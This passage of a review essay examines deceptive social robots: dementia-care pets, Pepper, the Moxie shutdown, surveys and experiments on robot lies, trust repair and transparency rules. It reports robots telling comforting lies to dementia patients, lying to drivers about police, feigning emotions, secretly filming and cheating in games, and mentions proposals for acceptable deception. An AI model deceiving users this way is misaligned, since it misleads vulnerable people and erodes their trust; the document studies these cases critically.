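The staff and researchers who ran the sessions may also have influenced what people believed. Only seven studies describe how the robot was introduced. In four, participants were told plainly that it was a robot, in two nobody said what it was, and in one a carer presented it much like a human baby. During the sessions, facilitators in eight studies explained that the robot was a machine, but in five studies, including some of those eight, they spoke as if it were alive, saying for example that it loved the person or was trying to tell them something.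 If a woman says that Paro loves her after a nurse has told her so, she may be trusting the nurse rather than misreading the robot. None of the 26 studies reports that anyone explained to participants afterwards what the robot was.

Wang and colleagues think people form quick, automatic impressions of a robot and can then correct them by slower reasoning. By their definition, a person is deceived if the first impression goes uncorrected, but not if they knowingly play along. This distinction seems sensible but is difficult to apply, because an observer can rarely tell which of the two is happening, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to say.

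### An hour with Pepper

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) studied whether a robot's shows of emotion mislead older adults without dementia, who can fill in a questionnaire. The researchers took the humanoid robot Pepper to two retirement villages. Seventeen people took part, and the researchers analysed results from 14 of them, aged 61 to 90. Each had eight sessions over four weeks, in which Pepper spent five to eight minutes telling them about the Seven Wonders of the Ancient and Modern Worlds.

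Ten people had four sessions with an emotional Pepper and four with an unemotional one, in varying order. The other four met only the unemotional version. When the emotional version was "happy", it spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its chin and made larger arm movements. When it was "sad", it did the opposite. Everyone answered questionnaires after the fourth and eighth sessions, and again at a final meeting without the robot.

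The researchers looked for false beliefs indirectly, reasoning that if people rated the emotional Pepper as more intelligent, or more of a social being, it might have deceived them. The ten people who met both versions rated Pepper as more of a social being than the other four did. But the ten gave similar ratings after the emotional and unemotional sessions, so the difference may have come from the people in each group rather than from the robot. It could also be due to chance, since the questionnaires covered 13 such qualities and this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

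Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow over the four weeks. Two people scored about 4 out of 5 at the first measurement and stayed there. Both had met the emotional Pepper, but so had most of the group. Their trust in the robot averaged 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.75 among the least attached. Four people said they would miss Pepper, including two with low attachment scores. The questionnaire may have missed some of those two people's attachment, or they may have enjoyed the visits more than the robot.

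At the end, the researchers told participants that emotional deception meant a robot showing emotions that might give its user a wrong idea of its abilities. Three people then said that Pepper had been deceptive, but all three thought this was acceptable because a more machinelike robot would have been unpleasant to deal with. Two of them were the highly attached pair. This counts against Sparrow's view that people who love a robot must secretly believe it loves them back, since both could recognise Pepper's emotions as a show. However, they said so only after the researchers had introduced the idea.

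The results are mildly reassuring about robots that teach, but the study was unlikely to find much harm. Van Maris and colleagues deliberately kept the emotional displays mild, and each person spent only about an hour in total with Pepper. Thirteen of the 14 had partners and said they were not lonely, which puts them in a very different position from a widower who lives alone and hears "I missed you" from a robot every evening. With so few participants, the study could also have missed even a fairly large effect.

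### Whether the benefits depend on a false belief

Researchers have studied Paro more than any other companion robot. Earlier work linked it to less agitation and depression, better communication with day-care staff, and lower use of painkillers and psychiatric drugs. But a systematic review of 11 studies of pet-like robots, most of them plush, for people with dementia rated the quality of the research as low to moderate.

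The newer review by Wang and colleagues does not make the evidence much firmer. Its Paro studies describe comfort, better moods and easier conversation, and one study of 11 people also describes less pain and better sleep. But the review lists no quantitative outcome measure for many of its 26 studies, which cover all kinds of robot. For the largest Paro study, with 138 participants, the only outcome it lists is that individuals responded differently. The review also includes a randomised trial of simpler robot cats and dogs with 83 care-home residents, which reported a reduction in neuropsychiatric symptoms, which include agitation and anxiety. A Paro costs about €6,000 and one of the simpler pets €110 to €130, so it matters to care homes whether the simpler pets work as well.

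Robot pets probably help some people with dementia, but a trial that compares a robot with ordinary care cannot show whether they help by deceiving people. A comparison with a similar toy that does not move or purr would be more informative. It would test whether the lifelike cues help, but not whether believing the robot is alive helps, since people can enjoy a purr that they know comes from a machine.

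To test whether people benefit more from a robot when they believe it is a living animal, researchers would have to record what each person thought it was and compare how much they benefited. The comparison could still be misleading, because people who believe the robot is alive tend to have more advanced dementia, which may itself affect how much a robot helps them.

Some people seem able to take comfort in a robot without holding a false belief about what it is. The best available clue is the study that reported less pain and better sleep. Its participants included people with mild dementia who chose to treat Paro as a real seal while knowing it was a robot. One described it as "like a real toy". In another study, some residents decided for themselves whether to play along with a robot or treat it as a machine. A carer can tell people like these what Paro is with little risk of spoiling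 the comfort. There is much less evidence about people with severe dementia, for whom the belief may well matter more.

### What carers notice

In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023) analysed interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Only seven of the interviewees had used pet robots with residents, but all 22 watched a five-minute video about Paro and a robot cat before the interview.

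Most of them thought it was an advantage that the pets looked real, and many were happy to go along with residents who believed they were. One said staff would ask a resident whether the "little kitten" was all right in its basket. Another described a woman who had very little language left but could still say how her cat was feeling. A third reasoned that believing a robot is real must benefit residents physically and mentally. This is an understandable guess, but the outcome studies have not established that the belief causes any benefit.

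The same interviews contain some of the clearest evidence of harm. One resident believed her robot cat needed milk and kept getting up to fetch it, which put her at risk of falling because she could not safely walk to the kitchen alone. She became irritated when staff stopped her. Wang and colleagues describe similar distress in another study, where people thought a meowing robot cat was asking for something and were upset that they could not provide it.

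Other problems could occur without any false belief. A resident in one Irish home became so possessive of her robot pet that she would not let anyone else hold it, and staff tried to get more robots for the others. Some homes gradually withdrew a robot because a resident's attachment to it was disrupting her day. In a study covered by Wang and colleagues' review, a person screamed and searched for a robot dog that staff had taken away to clean it and replace its battery. That person may have thought the dog was alive, but people also get very upset about losing things they know aren't alive.

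Interviews can show that these problems happen, but not how often. Koh and colleagues did not interview any residents, so their findings depend on what staff noticed, and staff may miss a resident who frets quietly about a hungry cat. The staff mostly treated the problems as risks to manage, not as reasons to give up the robots. They wanted to assess each resident first and watch how the person responded.

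Professionals can agree about what happens and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. For *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 health professionals and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. One doctor, who claimed to be "unbelievably honest", felt that using robots meant deceiving patients. The doctor had no objection to a stuffed toy, but thought that staff presented Paro as something else. Another interviewee saw no ethical problem, and compared the patient to a child playing with a toy car, since nobody would accuse an adult of betraying that child. This interviewee thought the patient's comfort was what mattered, provided the robot did not replace human carers.

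More evidence, such as a finding that robot pets cause a lot of distress, might change the second interviewee's mind. It would probably not change the mind of the doctor, whose objection was about dignity.

### What people would want for themselves

Some professionals in that study suggested that people should record, while they still can, whether they would accept assistive technology later. They added that carers should respect signs of distress when the technology is used, even from someone who had agreed to it in advance.

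Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, surveyed 825 American adults with an average age of 64. They showed respondents pictures of two talking robots, one of them ElliQ, and asked how comfortable they would be if they had dementia and their main carer let them believe that such a companion was human. About 69% said they would be uncomfortable, including 44% who would be very uncomfortable. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% were uncomfortable. Most respondents also doubted that a talking robot would make them feel less lonely.

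The sample was about 95% white, better educated than average and used to computers. None of the respondents was living with dementia, and some said they could not predict how they would feel if they were. Another 16 expected to have no opinion by then, or not to care. The respondents' answers are still relevant, because a carer who lets a patient believe something false often assumes that the patient would have agreed to it. The survey suggests that many people would not agree to be left believing that a machine is a person.

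Younger people who had just handled robot pets were much less worried. For *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) let visitors to a science gallery play with Paro and three other robot pets, then surveyed 67 of them, whose average age was 28. Asked an open question about ethical concerns, 40 reported none and only four mentioned deception. More than half said they would buy a robot for an older relative.

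The wording of the question affected the answers. When Bradwell and colleagues gave the same people a list of possible concerns to rate from 1 to 7, deception averaged 3.44, near the middle of the scale. Unequal access to the robots had the highest average, 4.72. Apparently, some people who do not think of deception on their own have reservations about it once someone mentions it.

The two surveys covered different situations, so their results need not conflict. Berridge and colleagues asked people about their own future and about mistaking a machine for a human being. The gallery visitors were thinking about someone else and had just stroked a furry toy. A woman could happily buy her mother a robot cat and still hate the idea of her own carer letting her think a talking lamp was a person. Neither survey can show whether robots deceive or harm anyone, and people's feelings may change when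 they live with one.

### When a child's robot shuts down

Moxie was a robot designed to form strong bonds with children. heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports that its maker, Embodied, promoted it as helpful for children with autism, anxiety or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Embodied also said its clinical studies showed that Moxie helped children make friends and regulate their emotions. In 2024 the company ran out of money and announced that it would close. The robots would stop working because they depended on outside servers that Embodied could no longer pay for.

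Sara Harrison's August 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review* described what followed. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026), a Longreads summary of the article, quotes her account of videos that parents posted online. In one, a child wailed, "I don't want her to leave." One parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated, and another hoped the company would allow a few days to say goodbye.

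These posts leave little doubt that some children were very upset. But parents are more likely to film a sobbing child than one who isn't upset, so the videos can't show how many children grieved or for how long. The Viennese psychologist Marion Kern told heise online that robots can become caregivers for autistic children and others who find contact difficult, and that losing one can be a serious problem. This is a reasonable professional judgement, but it doesn't measure how the loss affected Moxie's owners.

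Research on Moxie's shutdown has concentrated on responsibility. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, surveyed 72 people in the United States about who is responsible when a company breaks a child's bond with a robot, and proposed a framework for sharing that responsibility. Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) point out that companies often design a robot's first meetings carefully to encourage a bond, but pay far less attention to how it will end. Without a planned farewell, Moxie's owners had to comfort their children, explain what was happening and deal with the technical problems themselves.

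Newer toys may create similar bonds. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested three AI companion toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) using accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and found that they create emotional attachment through deliberate design features. Such tests can show what a toy does to encourage attachment, but not what a child believes about the toy or how the attachment affects the child. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, say there is very little data on children who form relationships with AI. They note that children have long been attached to stuffed animals and television characters, but those could not respond.

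The distress over Moxie is evidence of attachment, but not necessarily of deception. A child can know that Moxie is a machine and still miss it, just as children miss a lost teddy bear. Some children may have believed that it loved them or was about to die, which would probably have made the loss worse, but the videos do not show how many did. Telling those children the truth about Moxie's feelings might have helped them, but it would have done much less for a child who already knew and just wanted the robot to keep talking.

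If families misunderstood anything about Moxie, it may have been how much the robot depended on its maker, Embodied. Parents who knew that Moxie would stop working if the company failed could have prepared their children or bought something else. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reports that some parents suggested making the robot's software public so that others could keep it running, while others proposed subscription fees "far above" anything the company had considered. The drafters of the fourth principle feared that a manufacturer might invent needs for a robot and charge an attached family to meet them. Moxie did need servers, and these parents volunteered to pay, but a less scrupulous company could exploit the same willingness, even if the child knew exactly what the robot was.

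## How people judge robot lies, and what lies do to trust

People who don't know that a robot has deceived them can't say what they think of the deception. Researchers therefore use two methods. Some describe a robot's deception to people who weren't deceived and ask whether it was acceptable. Others have a robot deceive people in a laboratory, let them find out, and measure how much they still trust it.

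### Three stories about deceptive robots

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) used the first method in an online study of 498 people, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. Each person read one of three stories, which the researchers wrote to match Danaher's three kinds of deception.

- External-state deception: Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband Steven will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot says he will be home soon.
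- Superficial-state deception: A robot in a home goods store is helping a worker called Anita carry a couch. It complains about the pay and says it will be sore tomorrow, although it cannot feel anything. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her instead.
- Hidden-state deception: Alex rents a holiday house where a robot housekeeper does the cleaning. The robot films while it works, including when Alex is in the house, and Alex doesn't know.

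| | Comforting lie | Sore robot | Secret filming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 169 | 166 | 161 |
| Average approval (−100 to +100) | +22.7 | −39.3 | −74.6 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 60.4 | 78.3 |
| Readers who called the behaviour deceptive | 93 | 92 | 117 |
| Readers who gave a common justification | 98 | 45 | 38 |
| Readers who said it was not justifiable | 10 | 38 | 58 |
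| Readers who said nobody else had deceived anyone | 132 | 123 | 32 |

Readers thought the comforting lie and the sore robot were about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the first and disapproved of the second. So they do not seem to object to deception as such. Approval of the comforting lie had a standard deviation of 59 points, though, so many readers must have disapproved of it.

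Of the 98 people who justified the lie to Maria, 64 said it prevented harm and 34 said it spared her feelings. Nearly everyone who justified the sore robot's complaint said the robot was trying to bond with its workmates. For the secret filming, 23 people mentioned safety or robberies (there had been several nearby in the story) and 15 thought the owner might be checking the cleaning. These numbers don't measure approval, because the researchers asked everyone "How would you justify what the robot did?" and someone could answer that while still thinking the robot was wrong.

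The researchers also asked whether anyone besides the robot had deceived people. Most readers of the filming story thought so, with 111 naming the owner or manager of the house and 16 naming the robot's programmer or creator. In the other two stories, most people named nobody else. Even among those who pointed out that the robot that claimed to be sore was only following its programming, 62% did not accuse anyone else.

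This is a problem for the 2010 principles, which were meant to make people hold humans responsible for whatever robots do. Readers may look for a human deceiver mainly when somebody obviously gains from the deception, as the owner of the house might. Rosero and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students got harsh feedback while studying for an exam. The students blamed the source of the feedback less when it was a pre-programmed AI agent than when it was an avatar they believed a person was controlling. People might therefore blame a company less for a robot's lies than for the same lies from its staff.

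Something similar to the filming story has happened. According to Rosero and colleagues, iRobot was testing new software on Roomba vacuum cleaners in people's homes when the machines took pictures of young children and of people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. iRobot said the people concerned had accepted this in their user agreements.

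### Where readers and Danaher disagree

Danaher also considers hidden-state deception the worst kind. He would judge a robot's lie about the outside world as he would a person's, so he could approve of a kind lie to Maria. But he thinks simulated feeling is usually not deceptive, while 55% of those who read about the sore robot called it deceptive and 22% said it was not. Rosero and colleagues had expected this story to leave more people unsure than the other stories, because philosophers disagree so much about simulated feeling, but it did not.

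Danaher could reasonably reply that the story states that this robot has no feelings, whereas people usually have only a robot's behaviour to go by. He could also fairly say that one remark about sore muscles falls well short of the complete and consistent behaviour he requires.

Readers may also have disliked that the complaint meant another worker had to carry the couch. Rosero and colleagues suggest that some people saw this as manipulation. A robot that claimed to enjoy Anita's company might have seemed much less objectionable.

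Some evidence for this comes from a study of exercise robots by Katie Winkle and colleagues, covered in *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025), a systematic review of human–robot interaction research. One robot told people it was pleased and excited to be working with them. They did more repetitions with it than with a robot that made no attempt to be sociable, and rated it as more trustworthy. Most thought the robots were either not deceptive or deceptive in an acceptable way.

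In *It Is the Way You Lie*, Rossi, Falcone and Rossi (2024) tested all three kinds of deception on 63 people who played a game with an assistive robot. Superficial-state deception damaged trust the most. So simulated feeling increased trust in one experiment, but in another it reduced trust more than secrecy or lies about the world did. The feeling a robot simulates, and what it gains by simulating it, probably matter more than which of Danaher's kinds of deception it uses.

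The same problem affects the ranking by Rosero and colleagues, because they used only one story for each kind of deception. The lie was meant to comfort Maria, while the filming had no obvious benefit for Alex. If the care robot had told Maria that Steven wanted her to buy an extended warranty, the lie would still have been external-state deception, but few people would have approved. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that their stories differed in other ways, and recommend that future studies use several for each kind.

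Maria's story also rules out most alternatives to lying. In the story, the robot must answer, mentioning Steven's death may bring back painful memories, and the robot can't ask her doctor for help every time. One reader called lying "the least bad option", which may be right if the only other option is to tell her bluntly that he is dead. But the story doesn't mention that the robot could ask Maria about Steven, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a kind lie to a tactful and truthful reply.

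### Trust after a lie

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi looked for experiments in which a robot deliberately deceived people and the researchers measured the effect on those people. They found 16, with 2,663 participants in total, 1,565 of them from a single study. The reviewers could not combine the results statistically because the experiments measured such different things, and they describe the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

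Trust usually fell when a robot deceived people. In a small experiment with 14 adults, a robot denied its own mistake and blamed the person working with it. People then gave it fewer tokens in a game that measures trust, and found it less friendly, kind and responsible, but no less intelligent. In another experiment, with 37 people, players of a memory card game trusted a robot that gave wrong suggestions less than an honest one. That result is harder to interpret, because people would also lose trust in a robot that was honest but bad at the game.

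Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard studied what a robot can say once people discover its lie. Esposito and colleagues report that 20 people took part in person and 341 online. During a simulated emergency drive, a robotic assistant lied to them about the presence of police to influence their speed. In person, 45% followed the robot's advice, explaining that it seemed to know more about the situation than they did. Online, 31% followed it.

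After the drive, participants found out that the robot had lied. It then responded in one of five ways: with no apology, a basic apology, an apology that did not admit the lie, an explanation or an emotional apology. Trust fell whatever the robot said. In the online version, the kind of apology affected how far trust fell, but the in-person version had only twenty participants, too few for a reliable comparison.

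Apologies seem to work better after honest mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that an apology with an explanation is among the most effective ways to repair trust when a robot fails. By contrast, *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes tests in which a robot violated people's trust several times and tried apologies, denials, explanations and promises. None fully restored trust in the robot's integrity, although the next violation may have come too soon for trust to recover. Promises are especially risky because, according to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

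The difference plausibly arises because people have to decide whether to believe an explanation from a robot that has just lied to them. When the robot has only made a mistake, they want to know whether it will do better next time, and a good explanation can help them judge.

If the robot feels no remorse, an emotional apology for a lie is a second deception. Esposito and colleagues classify such apologies as deception about the robot's own state. It is also doubtful that designers should always try to restore trust. A driver who trusts the robot less after it has lied to her about the police is being sensible. If it is going to lie to her again, an apology that restores her trust will leave her worse off.

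Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2025) hope to limit the damage from a robot's lies by making them easier to detect. In *RoboLeaks*, they propose that a lying robot should show seemingly accidental signs, as a nervous person might blink or fidget. They suggest testing this with students who play a problem-solving game with a robot. However, a student who understands the signs won't believe the lie, and one who misses them is still deceived.

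### Cheating, teasing and fun

People can enjoy a robot's deception in a game. In a 2010 experiment by Elaine Short and colleagues, university students played rock-paper-scissors against a robot called Nico. In one version, Nico sometimes changed its move after seeing the student's. Students called this cheating and described Nico as though it wanted to win. In another version, Nico announced the wrong result, which students more often took for a mistake or a design flaw. Students found both versions more engaging than one in which Nico played fairly, though they judged the robot's character more harshly when it openly cheated.

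This suggests that people don't always recognise a robot's lie as a lie. If the widower finds out that his robot was wrong about his daughter's call, he may think it is faulty and ask for a repair, when he should ask who programmed it to say that.

In a second experiment, Marynel Vázquez and colleagues had 24 students play a multiplayer game in which a robot announced the winners. In some rounds, when players reacted at nearly the same time, the robot secretly evened out the results by giving the win to whoever had lost most often. Players found it hard to tell these rounds from honest ones, and learning about the trick didn't make them less willing to play again. But trust fell when deception followed honest play, and rose when honest play followed deception.

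Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, tested playful deception outside a game. Turkish ice-cream sellers often tease customers by holding out a cone on a long rod and pulling it away at the last moment. The researchers built a robot arm that does this with an imitation cone, bouncing it from side to side, twisting it away from an approaching hand, swinging it in arcs or waving it out of reach.

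The analysis covered 90 people. Each received the cone twice, in random order: once in the ordinary way and once after a series of tricks. Nobody warned them about the tricks. They rated each handover in questionnaires. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, a statistic for which 0.14 or more counts as large.

| Rating | Change with teasing | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
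| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| The robot's competence | Slightly higher | 0.06 |
| The robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| The robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| The robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| The robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Feeling of safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| The person's own sense of competence | Lower | 0.62 |

Doubling or halving the length of the teasing made no significant difference to people's ratings. On average, people were not willing to pay more for an ice cream from the teasing robot than for one handed over in the ordinary way. Those who had the longest teasing did offer more, about $9.90 compared with $4.60 for the ordinary handover, but the answers varied so much that Kim and colleagues advise caution.

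That people enjoy a deception is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't harmed their trust. Some of the loss may have come from the movement, not the deception, since people might feel less safe near a robot arm swinging a rod. To separate the two, researchers could compare the teasing robot with one that makes the same movements but never pretends to hand over the cone. Each person also met the teasing robot only once, and over more meetings they might have come to trust it once they knew the joke, or become tired of it. Some loss of trust is acceptable in a robot that sells ice cream, but not in one that hands out tablets.

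### When two robots seem to conspire

*Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) studied people who thought two robots had conspired against them. The robots looked like desk lamps and could not speak. Forty-eight people, with an average age of 23, played ten rounds of "Find the Lady", betting chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. One robot was the dealer and played against them, while the other pressed a button to recommend a card.

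For 24 of the players, the adviser was right every time. For the other 24, it was right for nine rounds and wrong in the last. That round was double or nothing, so players who followed the advice lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and bobbed up and down in celebration.

In interviews afterwards, 16 of the 24 players who got the wrong advice said that the robots had worked together to deceive them. One said the adviser had "back-stabbed" her and that "it was their plan all along". Only two called the advice a simple mistake. The 24 players rated the adviser as less competent and less warm than the other group did, though the difference in warmth was borderline. They also had more negative attitudes to robots in general on all three parts of a standard questionnaire.

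This gives some support to Sætra's claim that people who feel deceived by one robot become warier of others. The researchers did not measure trust between people, so the result does not support his larger worry that robot deception makes people trust each other less. They also questioned players straight after the game, while some were still angry, and they acknowledge that the effect may be temporary.

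The experiment can't fully separate betrayal from disappointment either, because everyone who got the wrong advice also saw the robots celebrate, while the comparison group received good advice throughout. A third group, in which the adviser made the same mistake and then drooped as if disappointed, would have shown how much of the anger came from losing. But the interviews do show that people need little evidence to suspect a plot, since they suspected one between two lamps that never spoke. A company whose robots work in pairs could therefore be accused of deception it never intended.

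### Why approval does not settle the question

Everyone who judged the robot's lie to Maria was a bystander. Unlike her, they knew that Steven was dead, that the robot was lying, and why it lied. Most adults in the survey by Berridge and colleagues disliked the idea of being misled about a talking robot if they had dementia. That is a different deception, but the result suggests that people may be less tolerant when they imagine being deceived themselves.

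In a commentary on the survey, Stine Johansen, a research fellow at Queensland University of Technology, asks who decides what justifies a lie and whom that decision protects. In Maria's case, it may partly protect other people. The story gives two practical reasons for answering her, which are that she will probably ask again and that her doctor can't deal with every question. A lie that spares the staff trouble may also comfort Maria, but readers who approve of it because it comforts her have not thereby approved of lying to save time.

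Approval also depends on facts that a story supplies but real life may not. The story ends as soon as the robot has lied, so readers could reasonably assume that the lie would calm Maria. If they had seen her waiting by the door that evening, some might have changed their minds about the lie without changing their moral views.

Even if nearly everyone approved of a robot's deception, that would not be enough to justify it. Suppose that after a series of burglaries, most people in a town accepted secret filming in holiday homes. Alex would still have a strong complaint against the owner, who could have told guests about the camera. Majorities can be wrong about what they owe to a minority, and when a robot deceives, that minority is usually a single person.

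Surveys are more useful for deciding whether something is deception in the first place. Danaher's definition depends on what people normally expect of a signal, and researchers can measure that. On the evidence so far, there is no settled norm for a robot that says it will be sore. About half of readers thought it deceptive, and the rest split almost equally between "no" and "not sure". Such norms may change as people get used to robots that talk this way.

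Measurements of trust are similarly limited, because a lie that nobody discovers doesn't reduce trust in the robot, but Sparrow and Sparrow would still say that it harms the person who believes it. The experiments matter much more to the Sharkeys, who judge deception by its effects, but most cover only brief encounters with an unfamiliar robot. They can't show how someone would react on learning that their robot companion of several years had been lying about their daughter's calls. Experiments on concealment are also scarce, according to Esposito and colleagues, although the public disapproves most of secret filming.

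Even so, interest in well-meant deception is growing. The TED_HRI Workshop's *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026) invited researchers to develop deceptive behaviour for robots that is ethically acceptable and respects the autonomy of older people, patients and children. Researchers would have to ask the people a lie is meant for, preferably before the robot tells it, whether it respects their autonomy.

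## Rules and designs that make a robot's nature plain

Designers who want a robot to deceive people kindly often assume that it would work less well if it were open about being a machine. Bryson thinks experiments should settle whether this is true, and she helped run some of the first. Lawmakers have begun to require AI companions to be open about being machines, although the question has no clear answer yet.

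### Showing people how a robot decides

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether people understand a robot better if they can watch it make decisions. Their robot, R5, was a small tracked machine that wandered around a pen looking for people. Its program contained six goals, including avoiding obstacles, protecting its motors and sleeping to save its battery. A screen could show these goals as a diagram and highlight whichever was in control.

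In one experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half of them saw the diagram alongside it. In the other, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, with the screen either on or off. Everyone then explained what the robot was doing and why.

| | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanations, video (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
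| Accuracy of explanations, in person (out of 6) | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, in person | 50% | 89% |
| Thought the robot was thinking, video | 36% | 65% |
| Thought the robot was thinking, in person | 46% | 56% |

The diagram clearly improved people's understanding in both experiments. Without it, even some people with science and engineering degrees guessed wildly. One thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket, and another wondered if it was working out how to complete an abstract picture. Wortham says in *What's that robot thinking?* that the robot had deceived these people, although nobody had intended to mislead them.

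Wortham finds it encouraging that people who saw the diagram were more likely to say the robot was thinking, because this suggests that a robot can engage people even when it is plainly a machine. That difference was of borderline statistical significance in the video experiment and could easily be due to chance in the science centre. But the diagram did not seem to make the robot dull. Of the 27 visitors who saw it, 12 said they felt happy, compared with 5 of the 28 who did not see it.

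The visitors' confidence is more worrying, because 89% of those who saw the diagram said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but their explanations scored only 59% on average. The diagram also named the robot's goals, so people could read part of the answer off the screen.

Companion robots may be harder to make transparent. In Wortham and Rogers's *The Muttering Robot*, the robot spoke its decisions aloud, which improved understanding about as much as the diagram had. However, Wortham's thesis, *Using Other Minds*, reports that a talking robot made people much more confident that they understood it, and suggests that talking robots may deceive people more easily than silent ones. People also found an animal-like robot more intelligent and likeable than a mechanical-looking one that behaved almost identically, and the animal-like appearance distracted them from the information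 about the robot's decisions.

R5's decisions were unusually easy to show because its program worked through a short list of goals. A language model has no such list behind each sentence, so a manufacturer would need another accurate way to explain why its robot said "I missed you". R5's task also didn't involve comforting anyone. The experiments therefore show that people can understand a robot better and stay interested in it, but they don't show that a lonely person would get as much comfort from a robot that explained itself.

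### When people know their partner is a machine

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, found a case in which openness had a clear drawback. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate, and both do well if they both cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit a partner who does. About half the people played against a person and half against a software bot. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite.

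People cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with humans (41%). The bot rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished a partner who kept defecting. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, even if it was really a person. Telling people they were playing a bot reduced cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, which wiped out its advantage. The researchers then told 190 other players that they were playing a bot, but that people do better if they treat it like a human. This made essentially no difference.

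Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might agree to a general policy of letting machines hide what they are, since a bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without giving itself away. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, but the comparison is weak for companions. The screen hides a musician's sex, which should not affect who gets the job, whereas many people care a lot whether their companion is a machine. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hopes society will "default to a right to know in most situations".

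The result may also have little bearing on robots with bodies. The bots could pass as human because players never saw them, whereas almost everyone can see that ElliQ is a machine. But its users may not know whether it feels anything, how much it understands or who receives their data.

In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), 144 children aged 8 and 9 met the humanoid robot Nao. Children whose robot was open about lacking human psychological abilities saw it as less humanlike and trusted it less than the others did, but felt just as close to it. In another experiment, with 276 children aged 8 to 10, similar information reduced both closeness and trust. In a third, by van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 168 children aged 7 to 10 each met Nao once, and neither the robot's description of itself nor knowing that somebody was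 operating it affected closeness or trust.

These results are too mixed to show that honesty spoils a child's relationship with a robot. A loss of trust can also be reasonable, as when a child decides not to confide in a robot after learning that it can't understand a secret. Openness is a more serious problem when a robot needs cooperation to do its job, for example when it has to persuade a child to practise reading.

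### Constant reminders

Matthias Scheutz, who warned about one-way bonds with robots, suggested that the law should require robots to continually remind users that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would work. People might become attached anyway, and the reminders might spoil the comfort that a robot pet gives an anxious patient. They are equally doubtful about his other suggestion, to give robots emotions or a sense of morality. The ethical rules programmed into robots so far work only in narrow situations, such as deciding whether to remind a patient to take medicine.

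Both objections to reminders are plausible, but probably for different people. A healthy adult who already knows that his robot is a machine may stop noticing the reminder after a week. A woman with dementia who thinks her robot cat is alive may be upset every time, because each reminder is new to her.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* (2026) reports a related argument about chatbots. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo think compulsory reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. They say reminders may still help in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. Their argument is a reason to test reminders before requiring them everywhere, but it comes from an opinion paper, which does not show how often reminders do harm.

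A robot could instead explain its limits when they matter. If the widower says he feels safe because the robot is watching him, it should tell him at once that it cannot see him fall. It has less reason to interrupt a conversation about his garden to mention that it has no feelings.

Designers can also remove misleading cues, so there is less to correct. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* argues that all chatbots could be less humanlike by default without necessarily becoming less useful. A robot that says "Good morning, did you sleep well?" is nearly as welcoming as one that says it missed its owner, and it needs no disclaimer. This is harder with a robot pet, because people buy it mostly for the purring and blinking.

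### Proof of safety and quality marks

The Sharkeys would rather make manufacturers and sellers prove that their robots are safe, as drug companies must. For sensitive uses, such as robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people, the law could forbid a product until its maker had good evidence that it improved well-being. The maker would also have to show that the product caused no psychological harm and did not undermine human rights.

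This would give companies a reason to pay for the research that the field lacks. But proving the absence of psychological harm is difficult, and the evidence for even Paro, the most studied companion robot, is mostly of low to moderate quality. A strict rule could keep a €110 robot cat out of care homes because its maker couldn't afford a large trial, while a rich company got a more manipulative robot approved. Unlike a pill, a robot can also change after its trial. A software update can alter its personality overnight, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need new evidence.

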